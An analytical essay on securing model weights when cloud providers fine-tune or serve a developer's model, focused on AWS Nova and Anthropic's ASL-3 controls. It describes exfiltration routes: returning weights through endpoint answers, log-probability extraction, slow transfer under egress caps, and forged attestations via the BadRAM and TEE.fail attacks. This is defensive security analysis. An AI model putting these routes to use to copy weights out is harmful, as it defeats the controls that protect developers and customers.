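Since February 2026, customers have also been able to serve their Nova models on SageMaker endpoints, using machines they select (AWS, *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*). According to AWS's *SageMaker Inference*, these endpoints accept only full fine-tunes and adapters already merged into the base model, while unmerged adapters run on Bedrock. Each endpoint therefore holds at least one complete model.

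AWS provides the serving program, and its sample code turns on network isolation, which stops the program's container from making outbound connections. SageMaker still delivers prompts and returns answers. An intruder who took over the program could not upload the weights to another server and would have to get them out through the answers. Network isolation also stops the container from looking up documents or calling outside tools while answering, so the customer's own application has to do this.

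It is unclear whether customers can turn off network isolation for Nova. AWS requires isolation for training jobs and models from AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell their software, according to its *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*. It would make sense for AWS to protect its own model the same way.

Network isolation would not protect the weights if customers could choose the serving program, because a customer's program could read the weights and return them as answers without an outbound connection. In the sample code, the customer enters the addresses of both the program and the model. AWS therefore has to reject any request that combines an escrowed Nova checkpoint with someone else's program, but its setup guide does not explain how.

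A model's answers can also reveal information about it. AWS lets customers request up to 20 log-probabilities per token and restrict an answer to a list of allowed tokens. This list might help an attacker in the same way as the logit bias in Carlini and colleagues' attack, if the endpoint applies the list before it calculates the log-probabilities.

### Machines, credentials and accounts

**Running one tenant per machine** prevents other tenants from exploiting a shared kernel or a flaw in the container software. But a rented cloud machine may share a physical server with other customers' machines, separated by virtualisation. For Nova Micro, AWS lists a machine with eight accelerators, which probably fills a whole server, and much smaller ones that may share a server. Giving each customer a whole server is safer, but it leaves expensive accelerators idle between jobs and rules out training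 several customers' adapters on one loaded copy of the base model.

Providers that run several customers' containers on one machine can refuse to grant the most dangerous permissions. According to NVIDIA's *Security Restrictions and Cluster Limitations*, its DGX Cloud Create service rejects containers configured to use the host's files, the host's network or special privileges. The service also blocks access to the connection that controls the container software, which a hostile program could use to start another container with more permissions. These rules stop customers from getting such access by requesting it, but an attacker could still bypass them by exploiting a flaw in the kernel.

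**Short-lived credentials** limit how long an attacker can use a stolen identity. According to a May 2025 report on Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. A provider can also give programs temporary credentials, so that each training job can read the weights only while it runs.

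Credential expiry does little against an intruder already inside a running job. At ten gigabits per second, copying the 140 GB base model takes 112 seconds, so a one-hour credential lasts long enough to copy it 32 times. Expiry works better against someone who finds an old credential in a log or backup. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Engineers who debug fine-tuning jobs would probably fall into this group.

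**Separate accounts** for customer data and model weights prevent an attacker from using one stolen identity to open both. Bedrock's deployment accounts work this way. The separation protects stored files better than a running job, because the training program has to read both the data and the weights.

Access to encryption keys can be divided the same way. If a customer uses their own key for a Nova checkpoint, AWS requires the identity that starts the training job to have permission to use the key, but not the role the job runs under. Someone who stole only the job role's credentials should therefore be unable to use the key. AWS is less careful in its setup guide for Nova endpoints, which gives the serving role full access to all of the customer's storage. Customers would be safer with a role that can access only the files the endpoint needs.

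### What an egress cap protects

An egress cap limits how fast data can leave the protected machines. At 10 megabits per second, the 140 GB base would take about 31 hours to leave, and the 168 MB adapter a little over two minutes. Lower caps change the times but not the ratio between them:

| Total outbound rate | 140 GB base | 35 GB copy of the base at 4 bits | 168 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
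| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 8 hours | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 3 days | 22 minutes |
| 36 kilobits per second | 1 year | 3 months | 10 hours |
| 43 bits per second | 825 years | 206 years | 1 year |

A cap on outgoing data that makes stealing the base model very slow, such as RAND's suggested ceiling, does little to protect the customer's adapter. Making the adapter take a year to steal would mean limiting everything the machines send out to about five bytes, or roughly one word of text, per second. No useful training service could work within that limit. Adapters therefore depend on other controls, such as strict limits on who can read the files and where the machines can connect.

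Even for the base model, a bandwidth cap only gives the provider more time to notice the theft. At 10 megabits per second, a thief detected after an hour has copied 4.5 GB, which is about 3% of the base but enough to hold 26 complete adapters.

The cap also has to apply to all the machines together. A job with 64 accelerators usually runs on eight machines, and if each could send 10 megabits per second, together they could send out the base model in under four hours. Checkpoint storage has to be inside the protected boundary, because saving 980 GB from a full fine-tune at 10 megabits per second would take nine days.

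In May 2025, Anthropic described its egress controls as "preliminary" and experimental. They limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, but the company did not publish the rate. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. Setting the limits had already helped, because the company first had to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also said it might move its weights to networks with no outside connection.

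The status of these controls in late 2026 is uncertain. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on model weight security, and the limits may now be tighter than those described in 2025.

These controls may not cover copies of a model on other companies' clouds. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent protections. Its list of these protections includes separation between systems, access approval, audit logs and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Bandwidth caps are not on the list, though it may be incomplete. A developer that lets customers tune its model on a partner's cloud would need to ask the partner for a cap.

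### Confidential computing during training

The controls so far leave the weights readable to whoever runs the machine, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's administrators cannot read, and NVIDIA's accelerators have supported a similar protected mode since the H100. Before releasing the key that decrypts its weights, a developer can request an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed statement of which software has loaded. This would be especially useful when another company's cloud trains the developer's model, because that company could run the job without its staff seeing the weights.

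Training is harder to protect than inference because it often needs more hardware. Full fine-tuning in the running example does not fit in a machine with eight H100s, so the weights that accelerators exchange must be encrypted or stay on links that nobody can tap. The H100's fast links to other accelerators are not encrypted, but NVIDIA added encryption for these links in the next generation, Blackwell. An adapter job is easier to protect because the base model and training state take up about 141 GB before activations and can fit in one machine.

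Researchers have also broken the processor protections that the system depends on. In the BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, they used about $10 of equipment to alter the chip that tells a computer how large a memory module is. This bypassed AMD's memory protection, and AMD released a firmware fix. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere, showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such keys can forge attestations, including for jobs that use NVIDIA's protected mode, and could trick a developer into sending its weights to an unprotected machine.

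These attacks require physical access, and chipmakers generally don't promise that their products will stop attacks like TEE.fail. The cloud company, whose access the developer wants to limit, has physical access because it owns the building. Confidential computing is therefore more convincing against a remote intruder or a single administrator than against a cloud company determined to steal the weights.

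Confidential computing also doesn't protect against flaws in the approved training program. Attestation can prove that the expected software is running, but a malicious training file could still exploit a bug in it. AWS does not mention confidential computing in its guides to Nova training.

### Which routes the controls close

The table shows how strong the public evidence is for each control on Nova. "Documented" means AWS describes the control, and "inferred" means it follows from other details AWS gives.

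| Route to the weights | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own training code | Fixed recipes and AWS's images | Recipes documented; ban on other training images inferred |
| Start-up script or custom machine image | No such setting on restricted groups | Inferred from the list of settings |
| Login to a training machine | No SSH in SageMaker training jobs | Documented |
| Shell on a restricted HyperPod machine | No connection for it | Inferred from the block on reading logs |
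| Data left by an earlier job | No warm pools | Documented; purpose inferred |
| Customer's programs on standard machines | Network separation | Documented |
| Outbound connection from an endpoint | Network isolation | Documented in sample code; unknown whether compulsory |
| Customer's own serving program | Check on the program's address | Unknown |
| Logs and metrics | AWS selects what customers see | Documented; size limits unknown |
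| Direct download of a checkpoint | Escrow bucket | Documented; bucket's access rules unknown |
| Slow transfer over a permitted connection | Egress cap | Unknown |
| Provider's staff reading memory during training | Confidential computing or similar | Unknown |

AWS may have a control even where it is marked "unknown." Providers have some reason to keep details private, since a thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit would know how slowly to copy the weights. But this secrecy means outsiders have to take the most important protections on trust.

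### How far outside audits go

Audits give customers and developers some assurance, though usually about the provider's general security. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside experts had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. It also listed certifications including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor checks over several months whether a company follows the controls it has described. ISO 27001 certifies that the company has a system for managing security risks. Neither normally requires anyone to try to copy a model out through a fine-tuning job.

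A control can also have exceptions. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, which makes it harder to tell from a list of controls how widely each one applies. Anthropic uses penetration tests, which can find such gaps, but its report does not include the results.

AWS's guides to Nova customization cite no outside audit of the image allowlist, the restricted groups or the endpoint checks. Independent auditors do review AWS's cloud, and customers can get some of the reports under confidentiality terms. These audits may cover parts of the system, but a general audit of SageMaker would not necessarily test the special rules for Nova.

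Customers can check some of the restrictions themselves, for example by trying to log in or open an outbound connection, but they cannot check whether AWS wipes a machine after a job or which employees can read the escrow bucket. AWS could test the controls more directly by hiding a harmless marked file among the weights and hiring an outside team to get it out, starting with only an ordinary customer account. Repeating the test with a file the size of an adapter would show whether the controls also protect customers' own models.
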